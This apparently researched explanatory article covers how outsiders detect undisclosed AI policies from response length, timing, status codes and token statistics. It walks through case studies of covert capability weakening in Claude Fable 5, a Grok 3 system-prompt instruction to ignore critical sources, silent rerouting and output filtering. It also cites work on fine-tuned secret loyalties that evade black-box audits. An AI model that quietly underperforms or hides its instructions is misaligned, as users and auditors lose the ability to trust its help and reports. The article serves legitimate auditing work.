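# Inferring undisclosed AI behavior policies from response length, timing and other outside signals

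## What is being inferred, and from which signals?

A large language model is a program that continues a text piece by piece. Most people who use a powerful one reach it on a company's servers, through a chat app or an API (an interface for other programs). They have black-box access, which means they can send queries and observe replies but cannot see the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behavior) or the provider's code and internal logs.

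A hidden policy is a rule that changes what users get and that the provider does not disclose to them when applying it. Under such a policy, the provider can block a question, add instructions to it, send it to a cheaper model or deliberately weaken the answer. To detect a hidden policy, outsiders rely largely on side signals, which are observable features of a reply other than its content, such as its length, timing or status code. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives a mundane example of the harm, in which a scientist relies on a model's advertised abilities, unknowingly gets a weaker substitute and ends up with findings that may be invalid.

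### One request, from prompt to reply

In many deployed systems, a prompt first goes through a guardrail, a separate filter that checks prompts or replies and can block them. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, for instance, runs both the prompt and the model's reply through classifiers. Blocking is the obvious hidden policy to look for here, and it may affect response time. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026) describes a setup that makes three model calls in sequence, first to check the input, then to answer, then to check the output. Requests that failed the input check came back in about half a second because the main model never ran, while those that passed took roughly 10 to 15 seconds.

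Checks can also slow replies. OpenAI warns GPT-5.6 users that some cybersecurity and biology requests go through an additional check that takes extra time. After a run of risky-looking requests, the check may temporarily apply to everything the account sends to certain models. This is a problem for auditors, because their harmless comparison questions may then be slow too.

Providers that disclose a block usually label it. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, when a safety classifier declines a request, the response has HTTP status 200 (success), a stop reason of "refusal" and, where one applies, a category such as "cyber". OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes an error code, cyber_policy, that can arrive mid-reply. A provider that wanted to hide the block could omit the label and send a generic apology.

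The provider may next add its own instructions, usually in a system prompt, which is text placed before the user's. Most system prompts are routine, but some may tell the model to be brief or vague on a subject, a practice called prompt modification. If the provider reports the number of input tokens (the units in which a model handles text), the count may be higher than the user's own words can explain. Hidden text can also affect answers to unrelated requests. In *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs*, Bhardwaj, Kaya and colleagues (2026) put a four-digit PIN in a small model's system prompt, told the model to keep it secret, and asked for lists of random integers. From a single list, they could identify which of four PINs was present, or that there was none, 77.2% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

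Providers can also reroute a request, which means sending it to a model other than the one the user selected. This is also called fallback, and the other model is usually weaker. One motive is cost, and Cai and colleagues also mention load balancing, where a busy provider shifts traffic to wherever there is spare capacity. In Anthropic's disclosed version, which developers can switch on, the response includes the name of the model that answered. If the first model declines before writing anything, the wait for the reply includes the declined attempt. Later turns can go straight to the fallback model for about an hour, so the message that caused the switch may be several turns back. When rerouting is hidden, the stated model name doesn't help because the provider fills it in, and the only remaining signals are changes in speed, style or competence.

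Generation itself has two phases. The model first processes the whole prompt and produces one token, and after that it produces the rest one at a time. Time to first token is the delay between sending the request and receiving the first piece of the reply. Time per token is the average gap between the pieces that follow. For a reply of *n* tokens that arrives as the model writes it,

total time = time to first token + (*n* − 1) × time per token.

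*Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) gives typical targets for chat services of 0.5 to 2 seconds for the first token and 50 to 100 milliseconds for each later one. If the first token takes one second and each later one takes 50 milliseconds, a 300-token answer takes about 16 seconds and a 20-token refusal about 2. The refusal is faster here because it is shorter, so a quick refusal does not necessarily involve a guardrail.

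A hidden policy can act inside this step through steering or fine-tuning. Steering adds a fixed pattern of numbers to the model's activations, the intermediate values it computes while writing, to push its output in some direction. Fine-tuning can train the model, or a small set of added weights, to behave differently on chosen requests. The original report on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, as quoted by Willison (2026), listed both methods, along with prompt modification, as invisible safeguards against certain AI-development work. The version Anthropic now publishes describes a visible block or fallback instead.

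Neither steering nor fine-tuning requires an extra check or a second model, so status codes and timing may look normal. An outsider then has little besides the content and token statistics to examine, and these may not be enough. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports on models fine-tuned to favor one party under a specific condition. Auditors using five prompting techniques detected this in 0% of cases when they did not know whom the model favored, even if they knew the condition.

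The output check and delivery come last. A guardrail at this stage can cut a reply off partway or replace it. If the guardrail needs the complete answer first, as in the three-call system above, the user receives nothing until the model has finished writing. Delivery can also remove evidence. When a developer has turned on Anthropic's fallback and asks for the reply in one piece, a decline mid-answer removes the partial text. The response still opens with a marker naming the model that declined, and the usage record still counts the discarded tokens. If a provider returned neither, an outsider would see only an unexplained delay.

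### What an outsider can record

*Behind the Refusal* (Hackett and Garraghan, 2026) sorts the outward signs of a guardrail into HTTP, lexical and timing signals. Inferring policies that weaken or reroute answers requires a somewhat longer list of signals, each of which also has innocent causes.

| Side signal | What the outsider records | What else can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Reply length | Tokens or characters per reply | Wording of the prompt, chance, the model's own refusals |
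| Time to first token | Delay before the first piece | Prompt length, queues, stored results from earlier prompts, the network |
| Time per token | Average gap between later pieces | Hardware, number of simultaneous users |
| Status codes, headers and usage data | The technical envelope of the reply | Rate limits, outages, software updates |
| Stock phrases | The same sentence in answer to different prompts | Refusal habits the model learned in training |
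| Token frequencies | How often each word or token appears over many replies | A system prompt, compressed weights, different serving software |
| Differences from other models | Replies to the same prompts from several providers | Different training data and house style |

Timing is especially easy to misread. Anwar and Keshvadi (2026), in *A Controlled Experimental Evaluation of Configuration and Cache Architecture*, ran the same model on the same type of graphics chip under two popular serving programs. With default settings and no policy involved, the median time to first token differed by a factor of up to 64, and a good part of the gap came from one scheduling option. *Behind the Refusal* (2026), the security company Mindgard's summary of its work with Lancaster University, reports that timing sometimes pointed to a guardrail where there was none, because an unprotected model can give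 shorter answers to malicious prompts.

Token frequencies need a little more explanation. In Anthropic's models a token averages about 3.5 English characters, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*, so it is often a short word or part of a longer one. At each step the model assigns a score *z* to every token in its vocabulary, and the software turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. Sampling temperature, *T*, controls how random the draw is:

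*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*).

If two candidates score 2 and 1, the higher-scoring one has a 73% chance of being chosen at temperature 1 and an 88% chance at temperature 0.5. Near zero, it is almost always chosen. But Anthropic notes that identical inputs can produce different outputs even at temperature 0. One odd reply is therefore very weak evidence, and auditors have to collect many replies.

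Some APIs report a token's log-probability, which is the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it. Zero means certainty, and more negative numbers mean less likely tokens. In an example from OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023), a model classifying a headline gave "Art" a log-probability of −0.028 (97.2%) and "Sports" −4.28 (1.4%). Reading these values directly takes far fewer queries than estimating them from thousands of samples. In March 2025, Cai and colleagues found that OpenAI and DeepSeek returned values for the top 20 candidate tokens, while Anthropic returned none.

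### Difference, mechanism and intent

Someone who says "this service is secretly filtering my topic" is making three claims. The weakest is that the service treats this topic differently from comparable requests, or differently from how comparable services treat it. A stronger claim is that a particular mechanism is responsible, for example that a guardrail, and not the model's own training, produced the refusals. The strongest is that the provider intended this to happen. Side signals such as response length and timing bear most directly on the first claim. Identifying the mechanism takes further evidence that rules out the alternatives, and showing intent usually takes something other than measurements, such as a document or an admission.

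It is easy to infer the wrong mechanism from a change in a model's replies. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took authentic models and added system prompts of the sort providers use. Two established tests, which compare the wording of replies with that of a reference model (a copy known to be authentic), wrongly reported a substituted model in 67% and 53% of cases. The wording had changed because of the system prompts, not because the model had been replaced. Wang and colleagues' own test, which looks at which software tools a model chooses to call, made this mistake 7% of the time.

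Some claims about mechanism hold up only because the researchers had inside knowledge. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), a study of how many refusals a guardrail actually causes, states that two text-only guardrails never received the images in a request. The researchers knew this because their own test software had removed the images. They make no such claim about a third party's guardrail that they cannot inspect.

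In *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models*, Arbabi and Kerschbaum (2026) compare a model's answers in one subject area with those of models from other providers to test whether it stands apart. The result is a relative deviation, and they state that they do not aim to determine whether a model contains intentional alignment. Rerouting requests changes what users get whether a provider does it because its servers are full or to save money.

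### Testing one suspected filter

Suppose an auditor suspects that a chat service filters questions about a particular dam collapse. The auditor writes 20 questions about it and, as a control, 20 matched questions about a different collapse, which the suspected policy should not affect. The service refuses 7 of the first set and 1 of the second.

The null hypothesis here is that both sets have the same chance of refusal. If it is true, the labels "suspected" and "control" are arbitrary, and shuffling them shows how often a split this lopsided would arise by chance. With 8 refusals among 40 questions, at least 7 of the 8 land in the suspected set in about 2.2% of shuffles. That figure is the p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. It is not the probability that the service has no filter.

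Cai and colleagues apply the same shuffling to whole texts. Their null hypothesis is that the provider is honest, meaning that for any prompt *x*, each reply *y* is as likely from the live service as from the advertised model (*P*actual(*y* | *x*) = *P*spec(*y* | *x*)).

The auditor has to decide in advance how small a p-value counts as a finding. This threshold sets the false-positive rate, which is the share of cases without a hidden policy that the test wrongly flags. Arbabi and Kerschbaum use the conventional 0.05, so their test should wrongly flag no more than one in twenty such cases if its assumptions hold. Researchers may want a much stricter threshold when measurements are noisy. *CacheProbe* (2026), which uses time to first token to detect whether a service is reusing stored prompt data, sets the threshold at one in a hundred million because network delays vary so much.

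Power is the probability that a test detects a policy that exists. Suppose the service normally refuses 5% of such questions. If the filter raises that to 35% on the suspected topic, the 20-against-20 test at the 0.05 threshold detects it about 69% of the time. If the filter raises refusals only to 15%, the test detects it about 9% of the time. With 200 questions on each side, the test would detect this weaker filter more than 90% of the time. A negative result from a small test is therefore only weak evidence against a policy that acts rarely.

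A low p-value shows only that the two sets of questions were treated differently. If the first collapse killed more people, the model's training may make it warier of that subject even if there is no filter. The credibility of a positive result also depends on the base rate, the share of tested topics or services that have a hidden policy. Where such policies are rare, false alarms can outnumber real finds even if the test is seldom wrong.

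## Which hidden policies have come to light, and how?

Anthropic itself disclosed the best-documented hidden policy. When it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it stated deep in a technical document that the model would give weaker help with some AI-development work without telling the user. Earlier policies at OpenAI and xAI came to light through odd pictures, a quoted instruction and a label in a web page's data. Reply length, timing and token statistics did not expose any of these policies.

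### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with a 319-page system card, a report on a model's abilities, risks and safeguards. The card also covered Claude Mythos 5, which has the same weights but fewer safeguards and went only to vetted partners. Fable 5's additional safeguards applied to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation (training another model on Claude's outputs to copy its abilities), and frontier AI development (building the most advanced models). In every area except frontier AI development, a classifier sent flagged requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, and the user got a notice.

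In the original passage, which Willison reproduced, Anthropic wrote that the safeguards for frontier AI development "will not be visible to the user". Fable 5 would still handle flagged requests, but Anthropic would make the model less effective through methods such as prompt modification, steering vectors or parameter-efficient fine-tuning (training only a small set of weights). Anthropic's examples of the targeted work were pretraining pipelines (which run a model's first and largest round of training), the infrastructure for spreading training over many machines, and the design of specialized chips.

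Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. Some accounts misreported the first figure, including *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Ready, 2026), the blog post that led Willison to the passage, which gave it as 0.03% of developers. The two quantities differ because one developer can send thousands of requests, any of which could trigger a rule.

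At 0.03%, the policy would affect about one request in 3,300. An auditor sampling at random from all of Anthropic's traffic would need about 10,000 requests for a 95% chance of including at least one affected request, and would still have to recognize it. Testing only the targeted kinds of work would greatly improve the odds, but the auditor would first have to guess which kinds were targeted.

People learned of the policy by reading the system card. In a Hacker News thread on the card, a commenter quoted the passage 52 minutes after someone posted the document, and Ready's post followed the same day. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* instead reports that researchers noticed Fable 5 quietly rerouting requests to a lesser model and found no mention of this in the documentation. Both details contradict the card, in which Anthropic disclosed the policy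 and ruled out rerouting. The error presents a disclosed policy as one discovered through black-box detection.

#### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic had different reasons for restricting this work and for hiding the restriction. It restricted the work, according to its *System Card* (2026), because it was concerned about speeding up AI development generally, and particularly about helping other developers build systems as risky as its own without comparable safeguards, though it was uncertain how severe these risks were. Its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, but a technical barrier would also stop people who were willing to break the terms.

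Anthropic gave its reasons for secrecy only after the backlash, in a statement from its developer account that Willison (2026) reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. Anthropic said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. It said it could target an invisible safeguard more narrowly, which let it release the model quickly with very few false positives.

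In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) explained that whenever a user visibly gets switched to a weaker model, they learn that their wording set off the classifier. Someone trying to get around it can then reword the request until the switch stops happening. To compensate, the provider has to flag more requests, including more harmless ones. A hidden safeguard withholds this feedback from evaders, but also from honest customers and outside auditors.

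#### The objections

Much of the criticism was about trust. Ready, who trains small models for a travel app, pointed out that when Claude gives bad advice on that work, the user can't tell whether the model made a mistake, the problem has no solution, or a hidden policy caused it. Ready also doubted that the boundary would hold, because ordinary software companies now do work that only AI laboratories did a few years ago.

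Ready's problem is hard, as some invented numbers show. Suppose 5% of Claude's ordinary answers on a task are bad, and the policy makes every answer it affects bad. If the policy affects 0.03% of requests, it accounts for only about 0.6% of the bad answers. For a user whose work triggers the policy half the time, it accounts for about 95% of them. The same bad answer is therefore strong evidence of the policy for one user and almost no evidence for another, and neither knows how often their own work triggers it.

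In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, asked why a visible classifier was good enough for cybersecurity and biology but not for AI research. The inconsistency made the policy look more like a way to protect Anthropic's market position than a safety measure. Lambert also called a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying its user "categorically misaligned".

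In *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, Goldman (2026) quoted Dean Ball, a former White House technology adviser, who said the "secret sabotage" policy strengthened the argument that AI safety had been hype to justify monopolies. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic was using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else who tried to do the same. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic researcher, warned that scientists applying AI to cancer or Alzheimer's disease could get weaker help with the AI part of their work.

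Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had a legitimate reason to restrict the work but that secrecy was a serious mistake, even on Anthropic's own terms. A hidden rule that affects 0.03% of requests could leave people worrying about 3% of them, and perhaps 10% or 50% of organizations would wonder whether an odd answer was deliberate. By that reasoning, a visible rule that applies ten times as often does less harm. Mowshowitz also noted that every AI company suppresses some outputs in ways users can't see, often through training. That does make the policy less unusual, but training a model to be cautious in general is different from detecting particular requests and weakening the answers to them.

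#### The reversal

Anthropic backed down within 48 hours. "We made the wrong tradeoff, and we apologize for not getting the balance right," a spokesperson told *Fortune*. The company said it would now visibly route flagged requests to Opus 4.8, as it already did for cybersecurity and biology, and give API developers a reason for each refusal. It warned that the visible version would be easier to work around and would flag more harmless requests while the company improved it.

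Lambert credited Anthropic with a quick change but said it did not fully restore trust. Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of restrictions.

On June 11 Anthropic also revised the system card. A changelog records the policy change, but the card no longer includes the original wording or the 0.03% estimate, so readers have to find those in sources that quoted the first version. Anyone who uses a provider's documents as evidence of a policy should therefore keep dated copies.

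The revised card still reports that early prototypes of the hidden version caused repeated reasoning failures in Mythos 5, along with what Anthropic calls apparent distress. Anthropic tracked the distress through outward signs and probes of the model's internal activity. The version it launched caused no more apparent distress than the model showed without the safeguards. Anthropic made the fix for the model's sake, but it may also have removed a clue to the hidden safeguards, since an outsider might have noticed the repeated reasoning failures.

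By September 2026, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, users saw a notice at each switch and a label naming the model that had answered. The classifiers read everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memories, so text the user never typed can cause a switch. To disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards, Anthropic now also charges for some requests that it blocks before any output, including those in frontier AI development. It could justify charging partly because its false-positive rates were lowest in the categories where it does so. Anthropic had feared that a visible safeguard would produce a flood of false alarms, but the number seems to have been manageable, at least for frontier AI development.

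The episode still shapes how people interpret bad answers. Screenshots of the outdated card circulated again in November 2026, when users accused Claude of sabotaging AI research, which Anthropic denied (Pearl, 2026, *One AI Company’s ‘Overcaution’ Seems to Be Many Users’ ‘Sabotage’*).

### Words added to DALL-E 2 prompts

Four years earlier, users had exposed a hidden form of prompt modification from the outputs alone. OpenAI's DALL-E 2 generated images from written descriptions. Users flagged biased images during its preview, and in July 2022 OpenAI announced a remedy in *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*. The company said it applied a technique "at the system level" when a prompt described a person without specifying race or gender, as quoted in The Daily Beast's *Image generators like DALL-E are mimicking our worst biases*. In OpenAI's own evaluation, users were 12 times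 more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds after the technique was applied. OpenAI did not explain what the technique did to a prompt.

Richard Zhang of Adobe Research found a way to expose a hidden policy in DALL-E 2 by leaving prompts unfinished. According to a 2022 report in the AI Incident Database, Zhang asked for a person holding a sign and ended the prompt at the words "that says". DALL-E 2 drew a Black woman whose sign read "BLACK". When Zhang asked for pixel art of a person with a text sign, again leaving the text blank, it drew a woman with a sign reading "FEMALE".

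The trick works because the prompt stops just before the sign's text. If the service adds a word to the end, the image model treats that word as the text and draws it on the sign. In an ordinary prompt, such as one for a portrait of a firefighter, the same word would change the person's appearance without appearing as text in the image.

The words on the two signs named race and gender, the two attributes in OpenAI's announcement, and in each picture the person matched the sign. Chance is a poor explanation for this, although two pictures are a small sample and image generators do put stray words on signs. The researchers believed that DALL-E 2 added words at random. If so, a single attempt that produces an ordinary sign is weak evidence against the policy's existence.

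In *DALLE*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user argued that people choose their words carefully to get accurate results, and that changing those words without consent could spoil the work, especially once other programs relied on the service. Users who complained did not necessarily object to diverse images. OpenAI later made prompt rewriting a standard step in DALL-E 3. Brookings' *Rendering misrepresentation* tested that version in March and April 2024. The system expanded a short request for a banana into a detailed description of a ripe one on a white background, and the testers could read the new prompt.

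### Grok 3's instruction about Musk and Trump

In February 2025, users of Grok 3, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, asked it who spread the most misinformation. Grok could display its reasoning, the text a model writes before its answer. There, users saw a reference to an instruction in the system prompt to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. The instruction removed some of the evidence the model would otherwise have used, but it did not block the question or slow the reply, and the answer could still look complete.

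A model's account of its own instructions is not reliable by itself, since models can invent plausible text. It becomes more credible when separate users get the same wording in separate conversations. In this case, xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin, who led the company's engineering, confirmed that the instruction had been in the prompt. He blamed an employee who had added it without asking for approval, and said xAI had removed it once users pointed it out.

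The users had correctly identified the difference in treatment and the mechanism, but they could not have known from the outside whether xAI's leadership had ordered the change. Babuschkin also said that xAI left its system prompts unprotected so that users could see them. In May 2025, after another unapproved change made Grok bring up South African racial politics in unrelated conversations, xAI began publishing its prompts.

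### ChatGPT's rerouting of sensitive conversations

OpenAI announced in early September 2025 that ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those showing signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, regardless of which model the user had selected. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer, and OpenAI expected them to handle such conversations better. The general plan was therefore public, but users got no clear notice when ChatGPT switched models in their own chats.

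Later that month, subscribers who had chosen the older GPT-4o complained that some replies no longer sounded like it. Many valued GPT-4o for its warm manner, which probably made them unusually sensitive to a change. Some then examined the technical data that ChatGPT's web page received with each reply and found labels, including "gpt-5-chat-safety", showing that a different model had answered.

Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, responded that OpenAI was testing a new safety routing system. The system chose a model separately for each message, so a conversation could move to another model and back. Turley also said that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked. This is weaker disclosure than a notice, because users have to suspect a switch before they think to ask.

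### What gave each policy away

| Case | What the policy did | What gave it away | What the provider then said |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2, July 2022 | Added words for race or gender to some prompts about people | Output: the added words appeared on signs in the pictures | OpenAI had announced a "system level" technique without explaining how it worked |
| Grok 3, February 2025 | Told the model to ignore sources critical of Musk and Trump on misinformation | Leaked prompt: the model repeated the instruction in its visible reasoning | xAI confirmed it, blamed an employee and removed it |
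| ChatGPT, September 2025 | Sent sensitive messages to a model the user had not chosen | A change in tone, then metadata naming the other model | OpenAI confirmed a test of safety routing |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Weakened help with frontier AI development | Disclosure in the system card | Anthropic apologized and made the safeguard visible |

Each of these policies left readable text, whether a paragraph, a word on a sign, an instruction or a label. Such text points directly to a mechanism, which response length and timing rarely do.

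The table can include only policies that somebody caught or a provider admitted to, and readable evidence is the easiest kind to catch, so the table doesn't show that side signals are useless. A policy that leaves only a small statistical trace could run for years without appearing in the table. For the same reason, the table can't show how common hidden policies are. Comparisons between models have also found topic-specific behavior in systems from DeepSeek and Meta.

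Outside signals would probably have worked much better on some of these policies than on others. With DALL-E 2, an auditor could have requested many pictures of firefighters before and after the change and compared who appeared in them. An effect as large as the one OpenAI reported should show up in a modest sample. ChatGPT's rerouting sometimes replaced a model that answers at once with one that reasons first, so a longer wait for the first word might have revealed the switch. For Grok 3, the obvious test would have been to ask the same question about Musk and other prominent people and compare the answers.

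Fable 5's policy would have been the hardest to detect from outside. Anthropic designed it so that the same model would keep answering, with little changed except the quality of its help on a narrow set of difficult tasks. An auditor would have needed to know how well the unweakened model performed on those tasks. Mythos 5 would have been the natural comparison, but only Anthropic's vetted partners could use it.

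The ChatGPT case suggests that weak signals can prompt useful investigation even when they prove little alone. Users first noticed a change in style, which might have had many causes. This led them to inspect the metadata, where they found the mechanism, and OpenAI's response then confirmed its purpose. Fewer people would have looked if nobody had noticed the change.

Providers also controlled most of the decisive evidence. OpenAI could have stripped the model label from the data it sent, xAI could have hidden Grok's reasoning, and Anthropic could have left the paragraph out of its card. Zhang's signs are the exception, because that evidence came from the policy's own effect on the picture. OpenAI could have removed it only by changing how it altered the prompts.

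## Did the model refuse, or did a separate filter?

A refusal can come from the model, which learned in training to decline some requests, or from a separate filter that blocks the prompt or the reply. Either way, the user may see the same short apology.

### Why the two look alike

Amazon's Bedrock, a cloud service through which companies rent models, can present a filter's message as the model's own reply. In an example from AWS's *Include a guardrail with the Converse API*, a developer sets up a guardrail against heavy metal music and writes the message it will return: "Sorry, I can't answer questions about heavy metal music." When the guardrail blocks a request, Bedrock delivers that message under the role "assistant", which it also uses for the model's replies. Only the accompanying data differ, with a stop reason of "guardrail_intervened" and token counts of zero. If the guardrail blocks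 the model's answer instead, Bedrock replaces the answer with preset wording, according to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*.

The developer can read these fields, but a person using the developer's app usually sees only the sentence. Even the developer can misread them, because Bedrock gives the same stop reason whether a guardrail blocks an answer or only masks a name or an email address in it. The developer has to turn on a detailed log to see which happened.

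Anthropic's "refusal" stop reason can also be ambiguous. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* lists it only for classifier blocks, and lists a 400 error for requests that fail input checks and ordinary text for the model's own refusals. But Anthropic notes in a guide to Fable 5's fallback that the model's own refusals can have this stop reason too, in which case the developer has to check the category field to distinguish them from classifier blocks.

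An explicit error code can identify what blocked a request. In *Azure OpenAI API*, a developer posting as dw-eastwind (2026) described getting an error on a routine product search while building a quotation system for industrial safety equipment. The error code was "content_filter", so the developer knew at once that a filter had stopped the request. If the response had been a generic apology, the developer could just as reasonably have suspected the model.

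It matters whether the model or a separate filter refused, because different people may be responsible. Whoever runs the service can add a filter or change its settings without retraining the model. The model's own refusals reflect its training, which another company may have done, and can appear in every service that uses the model. An auditor who confuses the two may blame the wrong company, or expect a refusal to disappear when the service changes its filter.

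A system's refusal count doesn't show whether the model or a separate filter refused. In one comparison in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, the researchers sent 100 harmful requests as images to the same model behind two different guardrails. One system refused all 100 and the other refused 91. Although the totals were similar, the first guardrail produced 99 of its system's refusals and the second produced none. The second was a text-only guardrail that never received the images, so all 91 refusals came from the model.

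Even a guardrail that works as intended may account for less than half of the refusals. When one guardrail in the same study received the prompts exactly as the researchers sent them, it blocked 28 to 30 out of 100, and the model refused another 34 to 44. The researchers ran the guardrail themselves and knew its block message, so they only had to count exact matches to separate its blocks from the model's refusals.

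### Looking for a guardrail from outside

An outsider doesn't know the block message, or even whether a guardrail exists. Hackett and Garraghan designed a method for this situation. The tester first sends ten harmless prompts on varied subjects, which should trigger neither a guardrail nor a refusal, to establish how the service normally behaves. The tester then sends three sets of ten suspect prompts, covering prompt injection (text that tries to override a system's instructions), jailbreaks (attempts to get a model to break its rules) and toxic content.

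Hackett and Garraghan designed their suspect prompts to set off a guardrail without needlessly causing the model itself to refuse. If the model would normally have answered and the service still declines, a guardrail is the more likely explanation. A tester learns much less from a request that almost any model would refuse.

The tester next extracts HTTP, wording and timing features from each reply. The HTTP features are the status code, headers and response structure. The wording features include explicit blocking language and any sentences that recur across replies. The timing features are the total response time and the estimated time per token. Hackett and Garraghan found the HTTP and wording features most reliable and used timing only as supporting evidence, since it can raise false alarms.

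For features measured on a continuous scale, such as response time, they used the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. It compares, at every value *x*, the share of replies in each set that are at or below *x*, and takes the largest gap:

*D* = maxₓ |*F*suspect(*x*) − *F*benign(*x*)|.

Suppose 7 of 10 suspect replies arrive within one second, none of the 10 benign replies do, and no other cutoff time gives a larger gap between the two shares. Then *D* is 0.7. If both sets came from the same distribution, a gap at least this large would occur about 1.2% of the time. The test can detect a difference in the spread of response times as well as in the average.

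For yes-or-no features, such as whether a reply contains a particular sentence, Hackett and Garraghan used Fisher's exact test. This is the same idea as shuffling the labels in the dam example. Suppose a stock reply appears in 9 of 10 suspect prompts and in none of the 10 benign ones:

| | Stock reply | Other reply |
|---|---|---|
| Suspect prompts | 9 | 1 |
| Benign prompts | 0 | 10 |

If the type of prompt made no difference, the nine stock replies could fall anywhere among the 20 prompts. They could be arranged in 167,960 ways, and all nine would fall in the suspect set in 10 of those. The probability is 10 / 167,960, or about 0.00006. A two-sided test also counts the equally extreme result, with all nine in the benign set, which doubles the probability to about 0.0001.

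So the service almost certainly treats the two sets differently. That does not show that it has a filter, because a model can learn a stock refusal in training. *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, presented by Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, reports 36 replies in which DeepSeek's model itself refused, all in exactly the same words. A Fisher test on that sentence would give a tiny p-value even though no filter produced it.

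Evidence for a guardrail is stronger when several features change together in ways that a model's own refusal wouldn't explain. A new status code or an extra header is stronger evidence than a familiar apology. Hackett and Garraghan also considered the direction of each change. For example, a rise in error codes or a drop in total response time is consistent with a block.

Once the tester finds a guardrail, the features that changed are a fingerprint of how it blocks. The tester can compare later refusals with this fingerprint to decide whether the guardrail or the model produced them. Comparing the three suspect sets also gives a rough idea of which subjects the guardrail covers.

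#### How well it worked

Hackett and Garraghan tested the method on nine guardrails, each set up to block in six different ways, in front of three models (GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash), for a total of 162 configurations. With 40 prompts per run, the method detected the guardrail in every configuration and raised no false alarms in the controls, which had no guardrail.

They compared it with two simpler approaches. HTTP signals alone detected 67% of the guardrails, because some ways of blocking left the HTTP response looking normal. A language model that read the replies and judged whether a guardrail was present detected 86%, but it also falsely reported one in 33% of the controls. Anyone who tries to identify a filter by reading a few refusals could make the same mistake, because a refusal can read like a filter's work when no filter was involved.

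The differences between harmless and suspect prompts were significant at *q* < 0.001. A q-value is a p-value adjusted for the number of tests. Without this adjustment, a tester who checked 20 unrelated features at the usual 0.05 threshold would expect about one false alarm.

Hackett and Garraghan then checked the fingerprints on 100 new prompts and got an average F1 score of 98%. F1 combines precision, *P*, the share of flagged refusals that really were guardrail blocks, with recall, *R*, the share of guardrail blocks that the fingerprint flagged:

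F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

If a fingerprint flags 50 refusals as blocks, 49 of them correctly, and misses one other block, then precision, recall and F1 are all 98%. Five of the nine guardrails reached a perfect score. The subjects each guardrail appeared to cover mostly matched its vendor's description, although one classifier sold as a prompt injection detector also reacted weakly to jailbreaks.

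These results are impressive, but the evidence on false alarms is thin. The language-model judge's 33% false-alarm rate would fit one false alarm among three controls, one per model. If there were only three, a method that wrongly flagged half of all unguarded systems would still have a one-in-eight chance of producing no false alarms. The 162 configurations are also less varied than they might appear, since each guardrail is used in 18 of them. Both authors work at Mindgard, a company that tests AI security, and at Lancaster University. Mindgard has a commercial interest in showing that such testing works, so a replication by an unconnected group would be valuable.

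The method also suits guardrails that block most of the suspect prompts. If a filter blocks 5 of 10 suspect prompts and none of the benign ones, the two-sided Fisher p-value is about 0.03, which would probably not be significant after adjusting for many tests. If it blocks 3 of 10, the p-value is about 0.21. A narrow policy, such as one on a single political event, would therefore take more prompts to find.

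A fingerprint also applies only to the system it came from. Another service may use a different block message or status code, and an update can change both, so the auditor has to rebuild the fingerprint.

### Answers that arrived before the block

An answer that starts to appear and then vanishes is much better evidence of a filter than an apology is, because it shows that the model was answering. In March 2025, Ablove and colleagues looked for such answers in five Chinese chat services. They worked with three experts on China's information controls to write 80 questions likely to be sensitive in China, and prepared each in English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese. They asked each of the 240 versions five times on each service, with web search turned on.

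A program typed each question into a new chat on the service's web page and saved the reply that appeared on the screen. The researchers also decrypted and recorded the traffic between their browser and the service, so they could compare what the service sent with what the page displayed.

The network traffic sometimes differed completely from what the page displayed. When Qwen was asked who the leader of China was, the traffic contained an answer that named Xi Jinping and described his position, but the page ended up showing only an error that mentioned a connection problem and possibly inappropriate output. Someone who saw only the screen might have blamed the network.

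The traffic also revealed filtering that looked like an ordinary refusal. DeepSeek sometimes blocked a question before the model began to answer, and the page showed a refusal without any warning. This looked the same on screen as the model's own refusal, but the traffic carried the label "content_filter".

All five services blocked some questions on arrival and some answers during or after writing. They differed greatly in how much they blocked and how openly they marked it.

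| Service | Questions blocked at least once, out of 240 | Most common stage | What the traffic showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 186 | Output, 79% of blocks | The full answer arrived, but the page displayed only part of it |
| Kimi (Moonshot AI) | 117 | Output, 53% | Part of an answer, then a content-filter message |
| DeepSeek | 88 | Output, 62% | Often most of an answer, then a content-filter label |
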